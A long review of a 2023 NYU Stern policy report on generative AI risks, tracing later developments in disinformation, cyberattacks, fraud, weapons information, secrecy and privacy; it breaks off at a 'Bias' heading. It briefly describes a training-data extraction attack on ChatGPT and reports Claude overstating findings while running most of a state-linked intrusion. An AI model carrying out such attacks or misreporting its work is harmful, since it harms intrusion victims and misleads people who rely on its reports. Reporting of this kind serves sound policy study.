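# "Safeguarding AI": Paul M. Barrett and Justin Hendrix's 2023 NYU Stern report on the risks of generative AI

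## The report, its authors and its reception in 2023

*Safeguarding AI: Addressing the Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence* is a policy report by Paul M. Barrett and Justin Hendrix on the harms of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, part of New York University's business school, published it on June 28, 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Barrett and Hendrix argue that the best way to prepare for any future threat from AI to human existence is to start regulating the harms that AI already causes or soon will.

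The report runs to 24 pages in four chapters. After an introduction, the second and longest chapter goes through eight near-term risks. The third covers the commercial "arms race" among AI companies and the question of existential risk, and the fourth makes four recommendations to companies and five to government. The eight risks are:

- corporate secrecy and the premature release of AI models
- disinformation
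- cyberattacks
- fraud
- privacy violations
- bias and hate speech
- hallucination, a model's confident statement of made-up facts or sources
- the decline of the news business

Barrett and Hendrix put secrecy and premature release first because they think this risk worsens all the others. Outsiders cannot judge a model's dangers if they cannot see how a company built and tested it. Two harms are left off the list and appear only in boxes beside the main text: the carbon emitted in training large models and the low pay of the Kenyan workers who labeled toxic content for OpenAI.

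### The authors and the Center

Both authors came to AI from journalism and the media business. Barrett wrote for The Wall Street Journal from 1986 to 2005, for part of that time as its Supreme Court correspondent, and then spent 12 years at Bloomberg Businessweek. He joined the Center as deputy director in September 2017, according to *Paul M. Barrett*, his contributor page on the news site NationofChange. He held that post for seven years and is now an adjunct professor at the NYU School of Law, according to Lawfare's more recent profile, also titled *Paul M. Barrett*. The Center named Ralph Bunche, a lawyer, as deputy director in July 2026, according to its announcement, *NYU Stern CBHR Names Ralph Bunche Deputy Director* (2026).

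In 2023, Hendrix was an associate research scientist and adjunct professor at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, and chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. He still runs Tech Policy Press and teaches at Tandon, and now also lectures at Cornell Tech, according to a Georgetown University profile, KGI's *Justin Hendrix*. Earlier, he directed the NYC Media Lab and worked for more than a decade on the business side of The Economist.

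Both men still write about AI policy. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, published in September 2026, Barrett (2026) cited the 2023 report and stood by its main argument. Hendrix's *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (2026), published three days earlier, covered the AI chief executives' calls for a slowdown.

Founded in March 2013, the Center describes itself as the first human rights center at a business school, with a "pro-business, high-standards approach." Its director is Michael Posner, a former US assistant secretary of state for human rights. Before 2023, most of its work on technology concerned social media, including reports on Russian disinformation, the outsourcing of content moderation and the legal liability of platforms. Three of the report's five recommendations to government reflect that background, extending proposals that predate ChatGPT: a stronger Federal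 Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law; compulsory disclosure by digital companies; and a federal privacy bill that had stalled in 2022.

Barrett and Hendrix thank Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Open Society Foundations for supporting the Center's work on technology and democracy. They list no AI company as a funder.

### How they put it together

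Barrett and Hendrix synthesized published work and ran no experiments or surveys of their own. Their 97 endnotes cite company papers and blog posts, academic work, warnings from police and regulators, and a great deal of journalism. They did little original reporting. They interviewed Mutale Nkonde, founder of the nonprofit AI for the People, about bias in training data. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, answered them by email about the erratic behavior of the company's Bing chatbot. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not reply to their interview requests.

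Barrett and Hendrix rely heavily on the technical paper that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, using it to discuss secrecy, disinformation, dangerous information and hate speech. This skews the evidence somewhat, because a company that tests its product and publishes the failures gives critics more to cite than a less forthcoming rival does. Barrett and Hendrix seem aware of the problem. They grant that the leading generative AI companies are more open about their products' flaws than social media companies are, though they call the social media standard far too low for this to count for much.

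Many of the risks Barrett and Hendrix list are predictions. They write that fraud "will likely proliferate" and that privacy violations "will occur," and for several risks they offer a laboratory test, an agency's warning or a single incident rather than a count of victims. ChatGPT was seven months old, and such counts mostly did not exist. Barrett and Hendrix do take care to flag in the endnotes several papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. But they also seem to have worked in haste, since they date a viral fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon to the month after June 2023, although the report came out in June and the NPR story they link to is from May 22.

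### How a large language model works

Barrett and Hendrix briefly explain the technology so that readers can see where the harms come from. They focus on the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical system of interconnected nodes that roughly resemble the brain's neurons. Developers train it on huge quantities of text from the internet, including Reddit posts, digitized novels, scientific papers and Wikipedia entries. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and a training program adjusts the model's billions of internal values, called parameters, to improve the predictions. The trained model writes by predicting a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again, a process Barrett and Hendrix compare to a "rocket-fueled autocomplete function."

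The transformer, a design that Google researchers described in 2017, made such models practical at great size. Barrett and Hendrix write in their glossary that a transformer encodes context "in symbols called tokens," which is slightly inaccurate. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model divides its text. The transformer weighs how much each token matters for interpreting the others.

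After this first stage, a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so developers fine-tune it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human reviewers rate the model's answers for accuracy, toxicity and other qualities, and developers use the ratings to train the model to give answers that reviewers prefer. OpenAI used both RLHF and red-teaming, in which testers provoke a model with problematic prompts, on GPT-4.

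Several of the eight risks follow fairly directly from this account. A model that learns from the open internet picks up prejudices and some people's private details from it. The model then produces likely text, with no built-in check on whether that text is true.

Barrett and Hendrix also use the comparison with autocomplete to reassure readers. They quote Calvin Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who held that a super-intelligent system, if one ever emerges, "won't be in the form of a large language model." The comparison is weak support for that conclusion. It describes the first stage of training fairly well, but RLHF trains a model toward something other than the most likely continuation. More importantly, knowing that a system works by prediction does not settle how capable it can become.

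### The spring of 2023 and the lesson of social media

The report came out after a busy half-year for generative AI. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reached 100 million regular users within two months, faster than any app before it. In February, Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, having estimated that each percentage point of search market share it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year in advertising. Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard, and invested $300 million in Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

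In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate AI but signaled that the company would keep releasing powerful products whether or not lawmakers acted. On May 30, more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Barrett and Hendrix were responding in part to that statement. They argued, without dismissing the worry, that even people who share it should want rules for present-day systems first.

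The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, published similar catalogs of harms that spring. On May 28, a month before his and Barrett's report came out, Hendrix interviewed two of the EPIC report's authors for a podcast, *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems* (2023). One of them, Ben Winters, told him that the excitement over generative AI had drawn attention to abstract future harms and away from ones that advocates had been documenting for years.

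The two catalogs list many of the same harms but sort them differently. EPIC's lawyers started from academic classifications of privacy and algorithmic harms, and sorted by the kind of injury a person suffers, such as physical harm, economic loss or loss of opportunity. Barrett and Hendrix mostly sorted by what the technology does or what people do with it. Their scheme is easier for a general reader to follow, but EPIC's is probably more useful to a lawyer, who has to show an injury before a court will act.

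Barrett and Hendrix added an argument from the history of social media that lawmakers should act on generative AI while the industry is young. In their account, the founders of the big platforms spent the 2000s promising free speech and personal connection, and won admiration for moving fast. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube then became havens for racist and misogynist trolls, Russian disinformation operatives and the rioters of January 6, 2021. Congress began to debate restraints only in late 2017, when the companies already had enormous economic power and political influence. Partisan polarization in Washington also helped them. Dozens of hearings from 2017 through 2022 produced no law to rein in the industry, whereas the European Union adopted rules on transparency and competition in 2022. Barrett and Hendrix conclude that generative AI "doesn't deserve the deference enjoyed for so long by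 social media companies." Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, had drawn the same lesson in a New York Times essay that May.

The history supports the claim that delay is harmful. It is a weaker guide to what Congress would do, because the polarization that blocked the social media bills persisted. Barrett and Hendrix themselves expected some senior Republicans to resist giving President Joe Biden a major regulatory bill to sign before the 2024 election.

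### Reception

Most trade press coverage of the report reprinted the Center's own press release. AIwire's *New NYU Report Identifies Tangible Threats Posed by Emerging Generative AI* (2023) reproduces the June 28 release, and CIO Influence, another technology site, published the same text with a promotional link inserted.

The release shows how the Center wanted people to read the report. In it, the Center presented electoral disinformation as one of the most concrete dangers, with the 2024 presidential election approaching. The report has no such ranking, and Barrett and Hendrix mention the 2024 election only once, in that remark about Republicans and Biden.

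Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, published *Generative AI Might Make It Easier to Target Journalists, Researchers Say* on the day of the release, according to the Center's press listing (2023). The story focused mainly on the safety of reporters. Barrett told VOA that generative AI would cut the work needed to run a harassment campaign or to dox a journalist (publish private details, such as a home address). He also said that people were confusing existential dangers with immediate harms and should not let talk of "killer robots" paralyze them.

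That warning came from the interview. The report discusses journalism mainly as a business that is losing readers and advertising, and it mentions doxing only in a general passage on privacy. VOA Learning English's *Researchers*, a simplified version for people learning English, presents the warning about doxing reporters as a finding of the report and twice misspells Barrett's name as "Barnett." VOA quoted nobody who disagreed with Barrett and nobody from an AI company, so even the independent coverage did little to test the argument.

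Barrett and Hendrix made their case to Washington in an opinion piece for The Hill, *We must address the AI risks right in front of us today*. They opened with a poll from a Yale University summit in June 2023, in which 42 percent of chief executives said they were concerned that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. They responded with the report's thesis and six of its eight risks. They left out corporate secrecy and the decline of the news business, but still demanded that companies disclose their data sources and tests. They also omitted antitrust law from the laws they wanted agencies to enforce.

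Policymakers appear to have made little use of the report. A quick search of the web and research preprints found no legislator, agency or scholar citing it, but could easily have missed a footnote or a line of hearing testimony. Citations to "Barrett et al., 2023" in the technical literature probably refer to *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, an August 2023 study whose first author is the computer scientist Clark Barrett, since a work with two authors would normally be cited as "Barrett and Hendrix."

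Later laws that resemble the report's recommendations are also poor evidence of its influence. Barrett and Hendrix say they drew their proposals from the European Union's draft AI Act and from principles the Biden administration had already set out, so lawmakers with the same ideas could well have taken them from those sources.

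## Deliberate misuse: disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud and dangerous information

Three of the eight risks, disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, involve people who set out to do harm. Barrett and Hendrix discuss a fourth danger, a model that gives out instructions for making weapons and committing other crimes, under fraud. They give much the same reason for concern about all four. A generative model does work that used to take money or skill, so more people can attempt the harm and each can attempt more of it. Whether actual harm increases also depends on things a model does not supply, such as an audience or laboratory experience.

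### Disinformation

Barrett and Hendrix define disinformation as falsehoods that people knowingly spread to mislead. Their point of comparison is the Russian campaign around the 2016 US presidential election, for which the Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people to create fake American social media accounts by hand. They argue that with an LLM, a handful of people could mount a much larger effort at a fraction of the cost, without the misused idioms and clunky cultural references that can give foreign operatives away.

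Much of this comes from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, Georgetown and Stanford. They expected cheaper text generation to attract more propagandists and to favor firms that sell propaganda. They also thought campaigns would become easier to tailor, perhaps through chatbots that talk to targets one at a time. Campaigns would also be harder to detect, they thought, because investigators often find them by spotting accounts that post the same text, and a model can word every message differently.

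Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but they called their task "inherently speculative." They also listed four things a propagandist needs, which Barrett and Hendrix left out: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that comes to believe it. Cheap, fluent text does little to help distribute propaganda and only somewhat more to make people believe it.

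Their most striking evidence is a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites. NewsGuard's analysts asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to write up 100 well-known false narratives, and it wrote all 100 (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster 2023, in *Misinformation Monitor*). The older GPT-3.5 had done so for 80 in January 2023. It added disclaimers to 51 responses, while GPT-4 added them to 23.

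The test shows little more than that GPT-4 would write propaganda on request. The analysts used leading prompts, at least one of which told the model to omit contrary evidence. They counted a response as misinformation even if the model went on to debunk the claim, and they did not measure whether readers believed any of it. Barrett and Hendrix also misattribute a quotation, writing that OpenAI told NewsGuard the findings might reflect "specific testing scenarios." According to Arvanitis and colleagues, OpenAI never answered their emails, and the words came from ChatGPT when they asked it about the results.

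NewsGuard repeated the exercise on GPT-4 in August 2023 and got 98 out of 100. Its later audits track how often chatbots repeat false claims on topics in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rate of 35 percent for ten leading chatbots in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a little over 28 percent for January 2026, but it covered eleven chatbots and only ten false claims. These rates are not comparable with the 100 out of 100.

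Chatbots seem to do better when people use them to check propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results.

Propagandists have used generative AI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, then tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. This is close to what Barrett and Hendrix predicted, though the operatives still needed real publications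 to reach readers.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Eight months after the 2023 report, Barrett and Hendrix shifted their emphasis from how harmful content is made to how it spreads. *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* (Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal, 2024) ranked the spread of false, hateful and violent content on social media as the leading technological threat to that year's elections, ahead of anything people might create with AI. It cited staff cuts at X, formerly Twitter, which had shed 80 percent of its employees by spring 2023, and at Meta, which had reduced its elections team from more than 300 people to 60. The 2024 report's position is more careful than the one in the Center's June 2023 press release.

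Barrett and colleagues reported a disagreement about deepfakes, which are AI-fabricated images or recordings of real people. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told The Economist in August 2023 that there was "not one convincing case" of a deepfake making any difference in politics. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought such skeptics were focusing on the technology's current state and overlooking where it was going.

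The 2024 elections mostly supported Nyhan's view. PolitiFact titled its assessment of the US campaign *Not the AI election*. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, since some campaigns had used AI for tasks such as translation. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. In the Knight Institute's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that a greater supply of falsehoods need not mean that voters see or believe more of them, because falsehoods were already plentiful and persuading large numbers of people is hard.

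The sample of 78 is weak evidence of how much AI content there was. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* noted that its own database and three similar ones each held fewer than 100 examples, and that even a Purdue University collection of nearly 500 was far from representative. Private messages and small local races are probably the hardest to monitor. But the trackers did not find a deepfake that swung a national election, which would be hard to miss.

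By 2026 American campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. These figures imply that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, which makes the multiple less impressive.

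The ads seem to have had little effect. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republicans suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Texas Senate race. Election results are weak evidence, since a losing party might have done worse without its ads. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

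Some evidence points the other way, and the best of it concerns conversations with chatbots. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues had volunteers talk with chatbots that argued for a candidate before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were around ten points. The volunteers had agreed to a long political conversation, which a campaign cannot easily arrange. Still, this is the personalized persuasion that Goldstein and colleagues anticipated, and it appears to work better than fake images.

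Fakes may also do harm without changing a vote. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily said the greater worry is that politicians can dismiss real recordings as fake. Barrett and colleagues had already described Donald Trump doing this with footage of his own gaffes. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, told Axios that a fake can affect viewers emotionally even when they know it is fake. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure in election results.

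Barrett and Hendrix were right that AI would make propaganda cheaper and more fluent. The damage they feared to elections has not appeared so far, and their 2024 ranking of the subject has proved more accurate than the prominence the Center gave it in 2023.

### Labels and detectors

Barrett and Hendrix wanted AI companies to disclose when content is AI-generated. Companies can do this in three main ways. They can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can later test for, such as a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words. They can use a provenance standard such as C2PA, which the 2023 report mentions, to attach a signed record of a file's origin. They can also use a classifier, which guesses from style alone and needs no cooperation from whoever made the content.

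OpenAI offered a classifier in 2023 to detect AI-written text. Barrett and Hendrix report that it caught only 26 percent of such text, but they omit that, by OpenAI's own figures, it also wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. If a teacher checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, the classifier would catch 26 of those and wrongly flag 81 that students wrote. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023, weeks after the report came out, because of its low accuracy.

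Barrett and Hendrix conceded that detection is a cat-and-mouse game, but by November 2023 Hendrix was far more pessimistic. He wrote in Just Security's *Experts React*, a collection of comments on President Biden's executive order on AI, that watermarks and detection tools "are never going to be reliable solutions at scale." Yet three months later he, Barrett and Richard-Carvajal again asked companies to label all AI content and look for better ways to detect deceptive material.

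The two positions are compatible if labels are mainly for honest users. A newspaper or campaign that follows the rules will leave a label in place, but a propagandist can paraphrase the text, take a screenshot that drops the signed record, or use an open model with its watermarking code removed. A label also does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is harmed whether or not viewers believe the image is real.

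Hendrix's pessimism looks justified so far. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even content they had generated themselves, according to Ahmed, who worked on the study. The chatbots did consistently push back against election conspiracy theories.

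Lawmakers have adopted the labeling idea anyway. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form, and China has required labels since September 2025. In the United States, sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections by the end of 2024, many of them with disclaimer requirements, according to PolitiFact. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) notes that there is still no federal law on the subject. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) found that many ads did not disclose their use of AI under this patchwork of laws. A disclosure rule for advertisers is much easier to enforce than a watermark, because the sponsor can be identified. Legislation could probably achieve more with this rule than with any other labeling proposal.

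### Cyberattacks

A model that can write and repair code can help people break into computers. Barrett and Hendrix worry mostly that such models will help novices. They cite a March 2023 warning from Europol, the EU's law enforcement agency, that automated code generation would be particularly useful to criminals who know little about programming. Europol also considered ChatGPT's safeguards easy to get around and thought GPT-4 would help these criminals more than its predecessor had. Analysts at the security firm Check Point reported hackers experimenting with ChatGPT soon after its release. Barrett and Hendrix cite no completed attack that depended on an LLM.

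Attacks of the kind Europol warned about have since happened. In its *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025*, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a scheme to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. Another was selling ransomware built with Claude and seemed unable to write the harder parts without help.

A third case fits it less well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though Claude also overstated some of its findings, which slowed the attackers down. The attackers were professionals, and they gained labor more than skill. Barrett and Hendrix had pictured a person who asks a chatbot for malicious code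 and then uses it. They did not foresee a model carrying out most of an operation itself, and in this respect they underestimated the risk.

Reports like these cover only the misuse that a company detects on its own service and chooses to publish. The cases show that criminals and spies use AI in real attacks, but not how often, or how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

Barrett and Hendrix acknowledge that AI also helps defenders. They mention Microsoft's Security Copilot, which summarizes threats for network staff, and similar products from Google, and suggest that the target of an AI-powered attack could, "in theory," use another model to fend it off. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find the same flaw, so a lot depends on whether the defender fixes it first. That probably favors large software companies over hospitals and local governments, which often patch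 slowly.

### Fraud

The argument about fraud resembles the one about propaganda, except that the target is one person rather than an electorate. In her May 2023 essay, Khan warned that generative AI could already write messages that seemed more authentic than the average con artist's. In a 2022 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind noted that a language model could personalize scam emails in bulk and carry on long conversations with victims. According to Barrett and Hendrix, the researchers also warned that a language model could imitate a person's voice, which would help a criminal steal that person's identity and take over their credit cards and savings. Cloning the sound of a voice, however, requires a model trained on audio.

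Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $10.3 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, to about $20.9 billion in 2025. But they had also more than doubled in the two years before ChatGPT's release year ended, from $4.2 billion in 2020, so the trend alone is weak evidence of AI's effect.

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count complaints that involve AI. It recorded about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4 percent of all reported losses. The count could well be too low, because a victim who falls for a fluent email may never learn that AI wrote it, though other victims may blame AI wrongly. The loss figure also doesn't measure how much of the money criminals would have taken by older methods. Fraud did proliferate, as Barrett and Hendrix predicted, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

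Barrett and Hendrix's main remedy was to enforce existing law. The FTC's basic consumer protection statute dates from 1914 and bans unfair or deceptive commercial conduct, whatever the technology. Barrett repeated the point to Just Security in November 2023, listing fraud among the dangers that the agency "already has authority to investigate and stop." The FTC had gone further in March 2023, suggesting in a blog post that a company could break the law by releasing a potentially harmful tool without reasonable measures to prevent injury to consumers. Barrett and Hendrix quote the post with approval.

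The first kind of case has been much easier in practice than the second. In September 2024, the FTC announced five actions, together called Operation AI Comply. Most were against companies that had deceived customers about what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer." The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews from little input. The FTC alleged that this gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation.

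The Rytr case is a fair test of the remedy, and it suggests that existing law is less dependable than Barrett and Hendrix hoped. The commissioners' reading of the statute changed between 2024 and 2025, though the statute did not. The FTC is also poorly placed to deal with scammers, because it brings civil cases and many of the people behind voice-cloning calls and phishing emails are anonymous or abroad. Barrett and Hendrix included criminal law and the Justice Department in their recommendation, but prosecutors have the same difficulty finding the culprits.

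### Dangerous information

Barrett and Hendrix rely on OpenAI's own account of GPT-4 for the risk of dangerous information. Before release, the model gave testers useful answers about how to kill people cheaply, launder money and buy an illegal gun. OpenAI retrained it to refuse, but conceded that the released version would still help people without scientific training find information relevant to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons more quickly. Barrett and Hendrix note that the same information was already available through ordinary searches. They also point out that OpenAI could retrain the model only on questions its testers had thought to ask.

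Being able to find information doesn't mean being able to use it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The tasks were chosen to represent the skills that a biological threat would require. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

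This is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one. So few people in either group finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a small change in the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40 percent, with an uncertainty range from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might gain more from a model because they can already do the manual work.

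The models have also improved since. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. Two months later, the company judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that Anthropic's tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability in advance. The evidence so far suggests that the 2023 concern was reasonable but premature for novices, though Hong and colleagues found their margin of safety in models that are now more than a year old.

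## Harms from how the systems are built and what they say

The other five risks on Barrett and Hendrix's list come from the data that companies train models on and the answers that models give to ordinary people, and most of them do not require a criminal or propagandist.

### Secrecy

OpenAI published very little about how it built GPT-4. It left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its technical paper, citing competition and safety. The company started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to "freely collaborate" with others, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that this approach had been wrong.

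Barrett and Hendrix's claim that secrecy worsens every other risk is more convincing for some risks than for others. Outsiders can test a model for bias or false answers without seeing its training data by sending it many prompts and counting the results. But they cannot use this method to find out whether a company trained on a particular newspaper's archive, or whether the model had already seen the questions on a test it passed.

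In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within days someone posted it on 4chan, a message board notorious for hateful content. The leak exposed the model's weights, or trained parameters, which let anyone run and alter the model. Barrett and Hendrix write that the code leaked, but Meta had already made the code public. Weights reveal little about training data, so releasing them does not end the secrecy that Barrett and Hendrix complain about.

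Barrett and Hendrix propose a compromise in which companies would open their data and training methods to vetted outside researchers. The researchers would publish warnings about problematic models but leave out details that would help a rival or criminal copy the models. Companies would also tell the public where their data came from and how they test for bias, privacy violations and hallucination.

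Companies have moved only slightly in that direction. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to the bottom two places in 2025. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release their models' weights but averaged only 30.

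The drop since 2024 probably overstates the change in behavior, because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies did withdraw information they had once published. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Barrett and Hendrix wanted Congress to require disclosure, and the European Union and California have since required it. The EU's AI Act makes companies publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to cover older ones. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries in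 January 2026. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Hendrix's own outlet, Tech Policy Press, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had published none.

The number rose as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries mostly a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, used its own grading scheme, and regulators may be more lenient. But no company had named the websites it crawled, which is hard to excuse because the official template calls for this information.

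The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). They went to more than 30 companies, and some concerned copyright and missing summaries, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

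California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and lists 12 things developers must disclose, including the sources or owners of their datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with general categories, such as publicly available information and data from users, and identified no specific dataset, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The statute sets no penalty of its own, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*. xAI sued to overturn it, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets, but a federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to AI CERTs' *California’s Data Transparency Law*.

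Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare data transparency rules to nutrition labels and argue that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The first EU and California filings support their argument, because a novelist or a newspaper still cannot tell from most of them whether a company used their work. Neither the EU law nor the California law gives vetted researchers access to the data itself, which was the more ambitious half of Barrett and Hendrix's proposal.

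### Privacy and sexual deepfakes

A language model can memorize parts of its training text, especially passages that appear many times, and repeat them. Barrett and Hendrix took this risk from Google DeepMind's 2022 paper and gave no example of a model doing it. Five months later, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues provided a good example. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to output training data, including real people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, they had to confirm the matches against a huge collection of public web text.

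Barrett and Hendrix's main real-world case was Italy, whose privacy regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. The regulator cited a possible breach of users' conversations and payment information, which came from an ordinary software fault, not from memorization. More relevantly, it also doubted that OpenAI had any legal basis for training on people's personal data. It lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI agreed to explain its data collection and let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine.

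Barrett and Hendrix's proposed remedy was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have made companies minimize the personal data they collect and let people see, correct and delete it. A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022. It then stalled because California Democrats did not want it to override their state's stronger law, while Republicans and industry lobbyists wanted a weaker national standard. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024. At the start of 2026, the United States still had no general federal privacy law, although about 20 states had passed their own.

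The 2022 bill would probably have done less about language models than Barrett and Hendrix suggest. It exempted most publicly available information, which makes up much of what AI companies scrape from the web. A right to deletion is also hard to apply to a trained model, because the model does not store a person's details in one place where a company could erase them.

Barrett and Hendrix also count sexual deepfakes as a privacy violation. By 2023, apps made it easy to put a person's face on a pornographic performer's body. OpenAI and Stability AI had added safeguards to their image generators, but skilled users could remove Stability's because the company published its code. A data privacy law that regulates companies would do little about a teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate.

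Lawmakers have moved faster on deepfakes than on privacy in general. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

The problem has also spread beyond obscure apps. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok chatbot produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days around the start of 2026. The estimate is rough because it was extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, but even a much smaller number would be alarming for a mainstream product. The EU has gone further than the United States by banning "nudification" apps themselves. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act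 ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and it is too early to judge its effect.

### Bias

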